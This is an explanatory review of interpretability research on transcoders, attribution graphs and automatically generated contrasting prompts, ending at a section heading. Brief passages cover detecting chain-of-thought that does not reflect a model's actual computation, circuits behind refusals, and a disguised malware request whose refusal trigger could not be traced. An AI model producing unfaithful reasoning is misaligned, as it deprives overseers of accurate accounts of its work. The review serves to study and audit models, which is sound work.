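Most neurons in an MLP layer respond to several unrelated concepts. One likely reason is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so they spread each concept over many neurons. Sparse autoencoders deal with this by splitting an activation into a few features, which often correspond to recognisable concepts. But they describe the activation at only one point in the model, so a researcher still has to work through all the neurons in an MLP layer to find out how a feature before the layer affects a feature after it.

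Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, avoided this problem by imitating the layer itself. A transcoder takes an MLP layer's input x and predicts its output. In simplified form:

a = ReLU(Ex)

predicted output = Da

The list a contains the activation of each feature, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training reduces the gap between the predicted and true outputs, with a penalty that keeps most features inactive. Each feature has an encoder vector (a row of E), which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector (a column of D), which it adds to the output when active.

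*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a way of analysing prompts with cross-layer transcoders. A cross-layer feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can add to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. This shortens explanations, because models often repeat the same information over many layers. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produced a seven-step chain consisting only of Copenhagen features. Cross-layer transcoders reduced this chain to features in the first layer.

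The team trained transcoders with up to 10 million features for an 18-layer research model and up to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. In the largest versions, an average of 88 features were active at each token for the research model and 235 for Haiku. Training takes a lot of compute. The team estimates that training a cross-layer transcoder with 5 million features for Gemma 2 9B, an open model, would take about 3,800 hours on one H100 chip.

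Substituting the transcoder for all the MLP layers gives a replacement model. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. These were only prompts where the original was right but less than 80% confident, so the easiest cases were left out. Even so, a replacement that disagrees this often is not a reliable guide to the original, and errors in one layer affect the next. Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement separately for each prompt they study.

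### Building an attribution graph

An attribution graph shows how active features influence each other and the output on one prompt. The procedure has seven steps:

1. **Run the model.** The researcher runs the original model on the prompt and stores its MLP outputs, its attention weights and the factors it uses to normalise the residual stream.
2. **Replace the MLP layers.** Transcoder features take over from the neurons. An error term at each layer and position supplies the difference between the true output and the transcoder's prediction, so the replacement now matches the original exactly on this prompt.
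3. **Freeze the rest.** Attention weights and normalisation factors keep their stored values. The input to each feature is then a simple sum of contributions from earlier features, tokens and error terms.
4. **Compute the edges.** The researcher chooses an output token and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later features and to that token's logit.
5. **Prune the graph.** An algorithm removes the nodes and edges with little influence on the output.
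6. **Group the features.** The researcher combines features with similar roles into "supernodes" and labels them.
7. **Test the explanation.** The researcher changes some of the features in the original model and checks whether the effects match the graph.

The edge from a source feature s to a target feature t has the weight:

A(s → t) = aₛ × w(s → t)

w(s → t) = Σₗ dₛₗ · (Jₗ eₜ)

Here aₛ is the source's activation, dₛₗ is the decoder vector it writes at layer l, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. The matrix Jₗ accounts for everything that carries information from the source to the target, including the frozen attention heads. The sum covers every layer between them.

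Suppose a Texas feature is active at the token "Dallas", and a feature that promotes the answer "Austin" is active at the end of the prompt. The Texas feature has an activation of 3 and a decoder vector of (1, 2) at a single layer. The Austin feature's encoder vector is (0.5, 0.25), so the dot product of the two vectors is 1 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.25 = 1. If one attention head copies the Texas feature's output to the final position with a weight of 0.6, the edge weight is 3 × 0.6 × 1 = 1.8.

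If a "capital" feature contributes another 1.5 and an error term contributes −0.3, the target's total input is 3.0. Features in these transcoders are active only when their input exceeds a threshold. If the threshold is 2, the target is active. Without the Texas feature, its input would be 1.2 and it would be inactive.

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten while losing about 20% of the behaviour the graph explains. Hundreds of nodes can still remain, so researchers group them. In a prompt that asks for an acronym, for example, three features respond to the word "Digital" in different cases and contexts. Only the word's initial D matters for the acronym, so Ameisen and colleagues treat the three features as one. They group features by hand because none of the automatic methods they tried was good enough.

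The final test is essential because the graph describes only the replacement model. But some of the tests are weaker than they look. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) explain that their interventions hold activations fixed up to a chosen layer, so features before that layer are guaranteed to respond as the graph predicts. They regard changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

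### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. One of their prompts was "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which Franco and colleagues later studied in a smaller model. Haiku answers "Austin", and it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin or worked out the state first.

The graph contains both routes. In one, Dallas features activate Texas features, which combine with features for naming a capital to promote "Austin". In the other, Dallas features promote "Austin" more directly.

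Interventions in Haiku supported the two-step route. When the researchers suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model gave answers that weren't capitals. Replacing the Texas features with California features changed the answer to "Sacramento".

This is strong evidence that a Texas representation helps to produce the answer. How often the method works this well is much less certain. Lindsey and colleagues report "satisfying insight" on about a quarter of the prompts they tried, an informal judgment rather than a measured success rate. They also chose to present successful cases, and even in those, their explanations cover only a small part of what the model does.

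Ameisen and colleagues checked the graphs more systematically by comparing the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graphs are a good source of hypotheses, but any particular edge may be wrong.

### What the graphs leave out

Like information flow routes, an attribution graph can explain any prompt without a second prompt for comparison. But each graph explains the choice of a single token, so a long answer would need many graphs.

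The largest gap is attention. Because the method freezes the attention weights, it shows what information moved between positions but not why it moved. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". Haiku's graph shows that the earlier "Sally" led to the answer "Sally", but not that attention heads picked out that word because it followed an earlier "Aunt".

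The same gap would hide much of the IOI circuit, as it does for information flow routes. It also affects multiple-choice questions. When Haiku correctly answered that the Second World War ended in 1945, the graph traced its answer "B" back to the "B" beside that option, but didn't show how the model identified the option as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say this limitation makes their graphs "essentially useless" in some cases.

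They suggest explaining attention through pairs of features, one at each of the two positions involved, but the number of pairs makes this difficult. If 200 features are active at each position, there are 40,000 pairs to consider for one head. Franco and colleagues' ACC++ traces the causes of attention directly, but it can't explain what happens inside an MLP, which transcoders can. Several of the 2026 studies described below still build their graphs with frozen attention.

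Error terms are another problem, because they feed into the graph but nothing in the graph explains them. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a request for password-stealing software, disguised with scrambled words and erratic capital letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error terms, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal. The transcoder's training data contained little text like this. The method may therefore fail on the unusual prompts that matter most for safety.

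The graphs also show only active features, although a model may give an answer because a feature is inactive. Haiku has features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar people suppress them. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". They expect contrasting pairs of prompts to be key to many future analyses.

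### The right output by another route

A transcoder can predict a layer's output accurately while computing it with a different mechanism from the layer's. Researchers call this mechanistic unfaithfulness. The two mechanisms may agree on the training data but diverge on other inputs.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, shows how this can happen. The original network computes the absolute value of each number in its input separately, using two neurons per number:

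|x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

A transcoder trained on random inputs learned the same mechanism. Olah then repeated one input, (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, …), so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder developed a feature that recognised this input and produced all three 1s at once, a shortcut the original network does not have. The penalty on active features encourages this, since one active feature is penalised less than three.

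Suppose the memorising feature's activation is x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 2, which equals 1 on the repeated input. If x₁ falls to 0.5, the activation also falls to 0.5, and the feature contributes less to all three outputs. In the original network, only the first output would change. An attribution graph based on this transcoder would wrongly show each output depending on all three inputs.

Olah also tried training the transcoder to match how the layer's output responds to small changes in its input. This removed the memorising feature, but some other features remained slightly distorted. He describes the work as very preliminary.

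*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that the cross-layer design creates a further risk, that the transcoder can skip a model's intermediate steps. Its toy network takes four inputs, a, b, c and d. The first layer checks whether a differs from b and whether c differs from d, and the second layer checks whether both are true. A cross-layer transcoder reproduced the outputs perfectly without using any features in the second layer. Its first-layer features acted as a lookup table, mapping the inputs directly to the final answer. Per-layer transcoders kept the two steps separate.

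The shortcut arises because the sparsity penalty depends on the combined length of all of a feature's decoder vectors. A feature that writes a vector of length 1 to each of four layers has a combined length of √4 = 2. Four separate features, each writing a vector of length 1 to one layer, have a total length of 4. Using one early feature therefore incurs a smaller penalty than representing each step.

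The two kinds of transcoder can also give different accounts of a real model. The MIT software licence contains the words "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or sell". When Gemma-2-2B predicts "sell", per-layer transcoders show general features for lists of verbs combining with features for words about selling. The cross-layer version mostly links the answer directly to the earlier words, as if the model had memorised the text. Nobody knows the true mechanism, so the cross-layer account may be right, and the intermediate steps in the per-layer account may not exist in the model.

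One objection is that unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions on new inputs. Lange, one of the researchers behind the argument, replies that two models could multiply every pair of numbers correctly, one by repeated addition and the other by the method taught in school. A description of the first would predict the second's answers perfectly but be wrong about how it reached them. The objection is reasonable if the aim is only to predict outputs, but less convincing if the aim is to find out whether a model reasoned in steps.

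Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge the risk. When they changed features in both the original model and the replacement model, the effects were similar one layer later, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grew over subsequent layers. They still prefer cross-layer transcoders because the graphs are simpler and error terms account for less.

If a cross-layer graph shows no intermediate step, the transcoder may have skipped one because of its bias towards shortcuts. The bias gives little reason to doubt a step that the graph does show and interventions confirm, as with Texas.

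### Where contrasts return

Researchers can build a graph from a single prompt, but they often need a second one to test it. Lindsey and colleagues took their California features from a prompt that replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland". This is close to an ordinary minimal pair, although the two prompts don't have to match token by token. The interventions also carry the familiar risk of pushing a model into states it would never reach by itself. To make Haiku give synonyms instead of antonyms, for example, the researchers had to set the synonym features to six times their natural strength.

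Contrasts also help with labelling. In *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, Birardi and Paulo (2026) group features automatically. A language model writes four or five "probe prompts" that vary the content of the original prompt but keep a similar sentence structure. The researchers then measure where each feature is active across these prompts.

Birardi and Paulo's rules labelled one feature in Gemma-2-2B as promoting saying "capital". The feature was active on "is" in the Dallas prompt, which could have meant that it only detected that word. But in the probe prompts it was also active on "the" and "as", each time just before "capital".

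To test the groups, they suppressed the features for one answer and strengthened those for another. With the grouped features, the model switched to the intended state capital in 72.8% of pairs, compared with 0.7% for random features from the same layers. The rates for the grouped features were 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These figures use the best combination of groups and strength for each pair, but they ran a similar search for the random features.

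The groups are clearly better than random ones, and in a test with Dallas as the target they did about as well as groups made by hand. But all four tasks use fixed sentence frames, such as "the capital of the state containing" followed by a city. Birardi and Paulo started with a method that works on any single prompt, but returned to templates to label features and test the labels at scale.

Friedman and Song (2026), in *Circuit-Diff*, keep the prompt fixed and change the model. They use the editing method MEMIT to alter one fact in Gemma-2-2B's weights, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They build an attribution graph for the same prompt before and after the edit, and look for features whose role has changed. The tokens match automatically because the prompt is identical.

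They tested the selected features by activating them in the unedited model. Across 24 edits, strengthening the top 5% of features that the graph comparison linked to the new answer raised that answer's score by 9.98, while strengthening the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. When they suppressed features linked to the old answer, selecting them by graph comparison worked no better than selecting them by influence, and sometimes worse.

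The edit also makes the transcoder less accurate, because it was trained to imitate the original model. One measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, tracks how much of the path from input to output runs through features instead of error terms. It fell by about 0.3 on edited facts, so some of the apparent changes may reflect the transcoder's poor fit. At first, 94% of the features in a typical graph seemed new. Friedman and Song reduced this to 14% by discarding changes no larger than those on prompts about other subjects. Those prompts serve as another contrast, and the facts come from the templated statements in CounterFact.

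### Planning a rhyme

One of the best-known claims based on attribution graphs is that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans rhymes in advance. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The graph for the last word led back to features for "rabbit" and "habit" that were active at the line break, before the second line began.

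The researchers then suppressed the "rabbit" feature and added one for "green", which changed the final word only when they did it at the line break. When they added features for planned words in 25 other poems, Haiku ended the line with the chosen word in 70% of cases and rewrote the rest of the line to fit. However, they found features for planned words in only about half the poems they examined.

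In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) looked for the same behaviour in open models using ordinary activation patching. They wrote five pairs of opening lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied the activation at the line break from one run into the other and checked which word the model's second line rhymed with. They scored the rhymes with a pronouncing dictionary, so the model could complete the line freely.

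In all the Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, patching the line break had almost no effect. Patching the last word of the first line changed the rhyme, in up to 74% of completions for the largest model. The Llama-3 models showed the same pattern. In Gemma-3-27B, however, patching the line break redirected the rhyme in up to 63% of completions. The 95% interval was wide, from 48% to 78%, because there were only five pairs.

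These results don't contradict the claim about Haiku, because Ma and Rui did not test Haiku. They suggest that not all capable models plan at the line break. Gemma's result also shows that patching can detect such planning when it exists.

The studies also used different methods. Lindsey and colleagues strengthened particular features, whereas Ma and Rui inserted natural activations and left the original rhyme word in place. Ma and Rui's test might show little effect in a model that stored a plan at the line break but could also attend to the rhyme word. Applying both methods to the same model would give the clearest comparison.

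Ma and Rui also found that simple classifiers could read information about the coming rhyme from the line break in the largest Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, even though patching there had no effect. Finding a feature for a future word is therefore not enough to show planning. In Gemma, five attention heads accounted for about 90% of the patching effect at the line break, while patching MLP outputs there had no effect. An attribution graph could show that these heads carried information about the rhyme, but not why they attended to the rhyme word.

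### Checking reasoning and code

Other researchers use attribution graphs to predict whether a model has made a mistake, which lets them work with text the model wrote itself. In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*, Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) built a graph for each step of Llama 3.1 8B's written reasoning. They summarised each graph in numbers, such as how many features were active and how strongly they influenced the output, and trained a classifier on them to tell right steps from wrong ones.

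They tested it on logical expressions, arithmetic and GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems written in ordinary language. The scores below are the percentage of cases in which the classifier ranks a wrong step as more suspicious than a right one, so guessing would give 50%:

| Dataset | Graph classifier | Best other method | Graph classifier, trained on one other dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical expressions | 75.9% | 58.8% | 61.6% at best |
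| Arithmetic | 92.5% | 76.5% | 69.6% at best |
| GSM8K | 70.2% | 62.6% | 57.0% at best |

The graphs contain useful information about errors, but the advantage is smallest on GSM8K, the most natural of the three datasets. The classifier would flag about 80% of the right steps there in order to catch 95% of the wrong ones. It also transfers poorly between tasks. Training on all three datasets together largely solves this, but a deployed model is used on many more than three kinds of problem.

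A good prediction doesn't show that the graph is a faithful explanation. On arithmetic, removing every measure of how the nodes connect lowered the score only from 92.5% to 90.9%. Zhao and colleagues do provide some causal evidence. When Llama multiplied two numbers before finishing an addition in brackets, setting one multiplication feature to zero corrected the mistake. They corrected another error by strengthening a feature, but they present both corrections as demonstrations and describe the method as too computationally intensive for routine use.

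He, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same approach to computer code in *CodeCircuit*. They built a graph for each line that Gemma-2-2B wrote in Python, Java or C++ and trained a classifier to find faulty lines. It outperformed methods based on the model's confidence or its raw activations. The programming tasks are more varied than a typical template. However, GPT-4o judged which lines were correct, so the classifier may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. Running the programs would be an independent check, although a failed test doesn't always show which line is at fault.

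Length is a more basic limit, because graphs grow with the prompt and a long piece of reasoning would need a graph for every step. In *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026) note that Zhao and colleagues' method works only for short reasoning. To detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect how the model reached its answer, they trace only a few tokens in each sentence, turn the resulting graphs into a summary of the model's internal computation, and compare it with a summary of the written sentences. A large mismatch suggests that the reasoning is unfaithful.

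This method outperformed the other detectors they tested on four datasets and required less computation than full tracing. But the score depends on which tokens they trace, and an important step could occur at a token they leave out. To choose the tokens, they look for places where the model's predictions were uncertain. They then replace each candidate with a different token, let the model rewrite the rest of the sentence, and measure how much the meaning and the model's next predictions change. The method still relies on comparing the original text with an altered version, even though the reasoning didn't come from a template.

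## Generating contrasting prompts automatically

Many methods for explaining a single prompt still need a second prompt, either to find the explanation or to test it. A researcher can write a few dozen of these second prompts by hand, but not thousands for prompts on unrelated subjects. Several projects from 2026 use software and language models to write them instead.

### What a generated pair has to satisfy

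To be useful for patching, an automatic edit has to meet four conditions:

- It changes the behaviour under study.
- It changes nothing else that matters to the model's answer.
- It leaves a prompt that someone might plausibly write.
- It keeps the token positions aligned, if the method needs this.

A program can check the first and last conditions by running the model on both prompts and counting tokens. A language model can judge roughly whether a sentence sounds natural. The hard part is making sure that nothing else relevant has changed, because which changes matter depends on the research question. Heimersheim and Nanda advise researchers to keep in mind which properties an edit changes and which it doesn't. Researchers can manage this for one template, but it is much harder for thousands of different edits.

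Suppose a user writes, "My brother takes warfarin. Can he have ibuprofen for his sore knee?" A good answer warns that taking both drugs increases the risk of bleeding. Replacing "warfarin" with "walks" would remove the warning and keep the sentence grammatical, but the brother would no longer be taking any medicine. Patching might then find components that respond to any drug name rather than the ones that connect warfarin with bleeding.

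Replacing "warfarin" with "levothyroxine", a thyroid medicine without this interaction, would be better because both prompts would mention a daily prescription drug. The prompts would still imply different illnesses, and the two names may not have the same number of tokens. Repeating the experiment with several drugs that lack the interaction would help, since components that matter in every comparison are less likely to be responding to an accidental property of one name.

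### Swapping words by rule

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, present a software library called CircuitKIT. It turns a table of data into prompts for circuit discovery, and if the table has no corrupted prompts, it can create them. Three of its main strategies aim to change the right answer:

- An entity swap replaces a named person or place with another of the same type.
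- A token swap replaces a word with another one-token word of the same part of speech.
- A role swap reverses who does what to whom.

Two other strategies, paraphrasing and inserting an irrelevant sentence, aim to keep the answer the same. They are unsuitable for finding a circuit because patching relies on tracing a difference in the answer. CircuitKIT uses them later to check that a circuit still works when the wording changes.

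The rules don't identify which word matters. In the warfarin question, a token swap could replace "knee" with "elbow", which shouldn't change the warning. CircuitKIT therefore offers checks on whether the answer changed as intended, how far the meaning shifted and how strongly the edits affected the model.

By default, the library drops pairs whose two prompts differ in token count, because edge attribution patching can't use them. It can instead pad the question in the corrupted prompt with neutral tokens, which keeps more pairs but introduces another difference between the prompts.

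Of CircuitKIT's 16 tasks, 15 support circuit discovery. The exception is IFEval, the set of checkable instructions that Senthil Kumar used. Seth and colleagues include it only for evaluating models, because they think following instructions "has no natural contrastive pair". This is a serious gap, since users depend on instruction following in almost every request.

Seth and colleagues describe the closest related work as generating synthetic templates for attribution patching, citing Haklay and colleagues. The description doesn't fit, because the language model in the cited study wrote schemas to label parts of existing prompts, not new templates. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* generates its prompt pairs with an algorithm, but they all follow a format the researchers designed.

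### A test on refusals

Seth and colleagues tested CircuitKIT on 334 rows of harmless requests, harmful requests and yes/no answers, using Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. In one experiment, they used the harmful request as the clean prompt, with the answer "No", and the harmless request as the corrupted prompt, with the answer "Yes". In the other, they used only clean prompts and found the circuit with IBCircuit, Bian and colleagues' noise-based method.

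| | Paired prompts | Clean prompts only |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery method | EAP-IG, on whole heads and MLP layers | IBCircuit, on individual neurons |
| Rows used | 265 of 334 | 334 of 334 |
| Circuit size | 256 of 364 components | 30,106 of 43,008 neurons |
| Main result | Recovered 85% of the refusal gap | Probability of the right answer was 0.90, compared with 0.87 for the full model |
| Running time | 4.5 minutes | 2.7 minutes |

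The length filter removed 69 pairs, or 21%. Both circuits kept about 70% of the units, so it isn't surprising that they preserved much of the behaviour. But the paired circuit scored 1.71 times as high as a random one of the same size.

The paired circuit did badly on a harsher test, in which Seth and colleagues set everything outside it to zero. The model's preference for "No" over "Yes" on harmful requests fell to −1.55, and it leaned further towards "Yes" than the full model did on harmless requests. The circuit's normalised faithfulness was −2.61. The circuit carries much of the difference between harmful and harmless requests, but it can't refuse by itself.

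The experiment doesn't show whether pairs are worth having, because the two versions used different algorithms, units and scores, and Seth and colleagues did not check whether the circuits overlapped. It also didn't test the automatic swaps, since both requests were already in the data. The researchers acknowledge that safety-relevant prompts may contain nothing to swap, and recommend that users supply their own corrupted prompts in such cases. The automatic strategies are therefore least dependable for some of the behaviours that safety researchers most want to explain.

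### Searching for the cause of a behaviour

An alternative is to start with something a model did and search for the edit that stops it. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, built a system called CHIVE that does this in four steps:

1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots.
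2. **Screen.** A second language model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, looks for unexpected behaviour and writes a yes/no question that detects it in a single response.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt. After each edit, the model under study answers another 30 times, and a classifier counts how often the behaviour occurs.
4. **Verify.** A judge model scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation.

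In one conversation, a user asked Gemma-3-27B to explain a script with the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b", only one response contained the error.

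That edit alone leaves other explanations open, such as Gemma handling code better when the names are short. But length is an unlikely cause, because "multiplier" and "offset" suppressed the error despite being longer than "max" and "min". The names "upper" and "lower" also triggered it. Isolating a cause can therefore take several edits with different side effects.

Many edits still fail to meet the conditions for a good pair. For Gemma, 4,714 prompts led to 1,408 investigations, from which Karvonen and colleagues took 4,433 claims that a particular edit would change a behaviour. They labelled a claim true if the edit changed the behaviour's frequency by at least 50 percentage points, and false if it changed it by 15 points or less. They then filtered the claims:

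- Removing vague causes and balancing the true and false claims left 1,637.
- Removing edits whose results an agent could not reproduce left 1,433.
- Removing edits that changed more than one factor left 1,294, or 29% of the original number.

The last filter removed about a tenth of the remaining edits. In some of these edits, the agent had deliberately tested several factors together, while others contained accidental changes to a long prompt. The first filter excluded cases such as a story whose main character changes from "Sarah" to "Anna" after almost any small edit. Excluding such cases makes the claims more useful as a test, but it also removes behaviour that depends on many weak influences.

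### Predicting what an edit will do

Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test whether reading a model's activations helps to explain its behaviour. Another language model saw the prompt, the response and a proposed edit, and had to estimate the probability that the edit would change the behaviour. In some versions, it could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

- an activation oracle, which answers questions about activations
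- a natural-language autoencoder, which describes an activation in words
- a sparse autoencoder, which lists the active features

The scores below are for edits to Gemma's prompts. A score of 1 means the predictor always ranks a true claim above a false one, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

| Information available | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
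| With the activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With the natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With the sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools helped any of the predictors, and two made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result was the same for edits to Qwen3-8B's prompts and for the full, unfiltered set of claims.

The tools usually described both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but the predictor already had both in the transcript. It lacked the connection between them. Among 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the natural-language autoencoder's output made the causal link explicit in only three cases.

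The autoencoder's description could also mislead the predictor. In one case, Gemma had to look up streamers' goals on the video site Twitch. It chose a channel the user had never mentioned, "xqc", copying the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. The autoencoder described the activations in terms of famous streamers, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default would make no difference.

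These results don't count against activation patching, because Karvonen and colleagues allowed only tools that read activations without changing them. An intervention could have approximated the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that activations may not contain enough information about causes, or that the tools may fail to extract it. In a summary for Anthropic, where three of the four researchers work, they conclude that causal claims based on such tools are only suggestive evidence.

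They also used CHIVE's data to train Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B-A17B to predict whether an edit would change their own behaviour. Both models improved substantially on new cases, including simulated safety tests from a source they had not trained on, and predicted nearly as well as Claude Opus 4.8 did from reading the same transcripts.

The training also transferred to a different kind of test, in which a user gives an opinion on a moral conflict and the model has to say whether its verdict would change without that opinion. Before training, Qwen3-8B said "yes" every time. After training, it said "yes" in 82% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and in 9% of those where it hadn't. The larger model still said "yes" too rarely, in only 11% of the cases where the opinion had mattered.

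Success at this task doesn't mean a model can observe its own workings. When Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on the same data about one of them, the other predicted that model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. The models may have learned general patterns in how prompts affect answers. Training them to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results.

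### Removing a shortcut from the text

CHIVE mostly uses language models to check whether an edit was clean, but a program can check some simple properties of a text. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses such properties to study shortcuts in text classifiers.

One task is to decide whether a second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The word "never" is more common in contradictions, so a classifier might rely on the word without comparing the sentences. GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns of this kind, each with a short piece of code to detect it. Checking the code and removing near-duplicates reduced these to 172. Statistical tests and a ranking then selected the top ten, a limit set in advance.

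To test whether the classifier relied on a pattern, GPT-4o rewrote sentences to remove the pattern without changing the right answer. Code confirmed that the pattern was gone, and a different language model, Qwen3-32B, checked that the right answer was the same. When an edit was rejected, GPT-4o received feedback and tried again. If the classifier had relied on the pattern, its confidence in the answer associated with that pattern should fall.

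Nine of the ten patterns passed this test for the classifier BERT, and six passed for RoBERTa. Reducing the number of words the two sentences shared had the largest effect, lowering the probability of "follows" by an average of 15 percentage points. The pattern most strongly associated with an answer in the data failed for both classifiers, but with only 27 edited examples, the test could easily have missed a real effect.

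Ravuru and Srivastava also applied the method to film reviews, where words such as "excellent" are legitimate evidence of a positive opinion. None of the 13 patterns they could test met the method's criteria for a shortcut. An edit that keeps the review positive has to express the same opinion in other words, so a good classifier should give much the same answer. The result is a useful check that the method doesn't label every correlated word a shortcut.

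A human reviewer examined 100 accepted edits and found that 94 preserved the right answer and 98 removed the pattern. The errors tended to be subtle, such as changing "never" to "rarely". But an edit can preserve the right answer and still change something else that matters. For example, reducing the number of words two sentences share requires changing their wording, and the new words may affect the classifier in other ways. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that an edit cannot hold every other property fixed.

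### Patching between two ways of saying the same thing

CHIVE and *UNMASK* measure only outputs. Huang, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of Linguistic Realization Choices on LLM Stance*, also patch between generated rewrites. They took 239 policy statements from websites that help voters compare parties and asked four Gemma and Qwen models to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7.

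The dataset already had two versions of each statement that reversed its meaning. Qwen3-8B generated four more types of rewrite that were meant to preserve the meaning, and the researchers checked them all by hand. Of a possible 956 rewrites, 790 were usable. Two of the types shifted the emphasis, as in "What the organizers should request is ...", and produced 238 and 236 usable rewrites. Switching between active and passive produced only 194, and replacing a verb with a phrase, such as "make a request for" instead of "request", produced only 122.

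Even valid rewrites can sound unnatural. In one of the published examples, a certificate "should be able to be requested", which few people would write. If a model's answer changes, the cause may be the awkward phrasing rather than the passive construction.

The rewrites that preserved the meaning moved Gemma-3-4B's answers by about 0.6 to 1.2 points on average, depending on the type of rewrite. Random variation between repeated answers accounted for at most about 0.4 points. Among pairs where a model clearly agreed or disagreed with both versions, its position was inconsistent with the change in meaning in 0% to 27% of cases, depending on the model and the rewrite. Larger models were more consistent, but also more often neutral.

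For the patching experiment, Huang and colleagues copied activations from the original statement into the rewritten one and measured how far the answers moved back along the scale toward the original answer. They patched only the final position of the prompt because the two versions often differed in length. Replacing the entire output of a middle or late layer restored the original answer best.

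This result is partly guaranteed because the last layer's output at the final position determines the answer, so the informative part is how early the restoration begins. Huang and colleagues say they found places where a patch can restore the answer, not where the change originated. Finding the origin would require patching the reworded part of the statement, where the positions don't match.

The experiment also needed rewrites that changed the answer often enough to study. For the two larger models, only those that reversed the meaning did so. As models become less sensitive to wording, rewrites that preserve the meaning provide fewer pairs for patching.

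### Which prompts survive the checks

The four projects report their losses at different stages, so the figures below aren't a ranking:

| Project | Starting material | What remained | Main reasons for losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitKIT | 334 pairs of requests | 265 (79%) | Different numbers of tokens |
| CHIVE, for Gemma | 4,433 claims about edits | 1,294 (29%) | Vague causes, balancing, unreproducible results, several changes at once |
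| *UNMASK* | 625 patterns | 10 selected, of which 9 and 6 passed for the two classifiers | Faulty code, duplicates, weak evidence, the limit of ten |
| Huang and colleagues | 956 possible rewrites | 790 (83%) | No valid version of the sentence |

A high yield isn't necessarily good, because the prompts that pass the filter may differ from those it rejects. Before circuit discovery, CircuitKIT can check that the two prompts have the same number of tokens, the answer is a single token, the model is usually right and the logit difference is clear. Templates are designed to meet these requirements. A filter that applies them to real conversations will favour short questions with one-word answers and reject a request for several paragraphs of advice, however well someone edits it.

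Researchers could measure this bias by comparing the prompts they keep with those they reject, for example in length, subject and type of answer. Seth and colleagues don't describe the 69 pairs they dropped. CHIVE keeps a wider range of prompts because it needs neither aligned tokens nor one-token answers, but it avoids these requirements only by not looking inside the model.

### From a cause in the prompt to a mechanism in the model

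Karvonen and colleagues say that their explanations concern behaviour, not internal computation. In the randomNum example, the edits show that the parameter names cause Gemma's error, but at least two mechanisms could explain this. Gemma might take the range from the names without doing any arithmetic, or it might compute the right range, which the names then override. Renaming the parameters would prevent the error in either case.

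Patching could help decide between them. If "max", "min", "a" and "b" are each one token, the two versions of the script line up token by token. A researcher could add the same explanation after both versions, cut it off just before the upper limit, and compare the log-probabilities of "11" and "9". Patching each component of the model in turn would show which ones carry the influence of the names.

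The researcher could then disable those components late in the original run. If the names had overridden a finished calculation, the model should now favour 11. If the model had never done the calculation, it should not particularly favour 11.

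## What template results can show about deployed models

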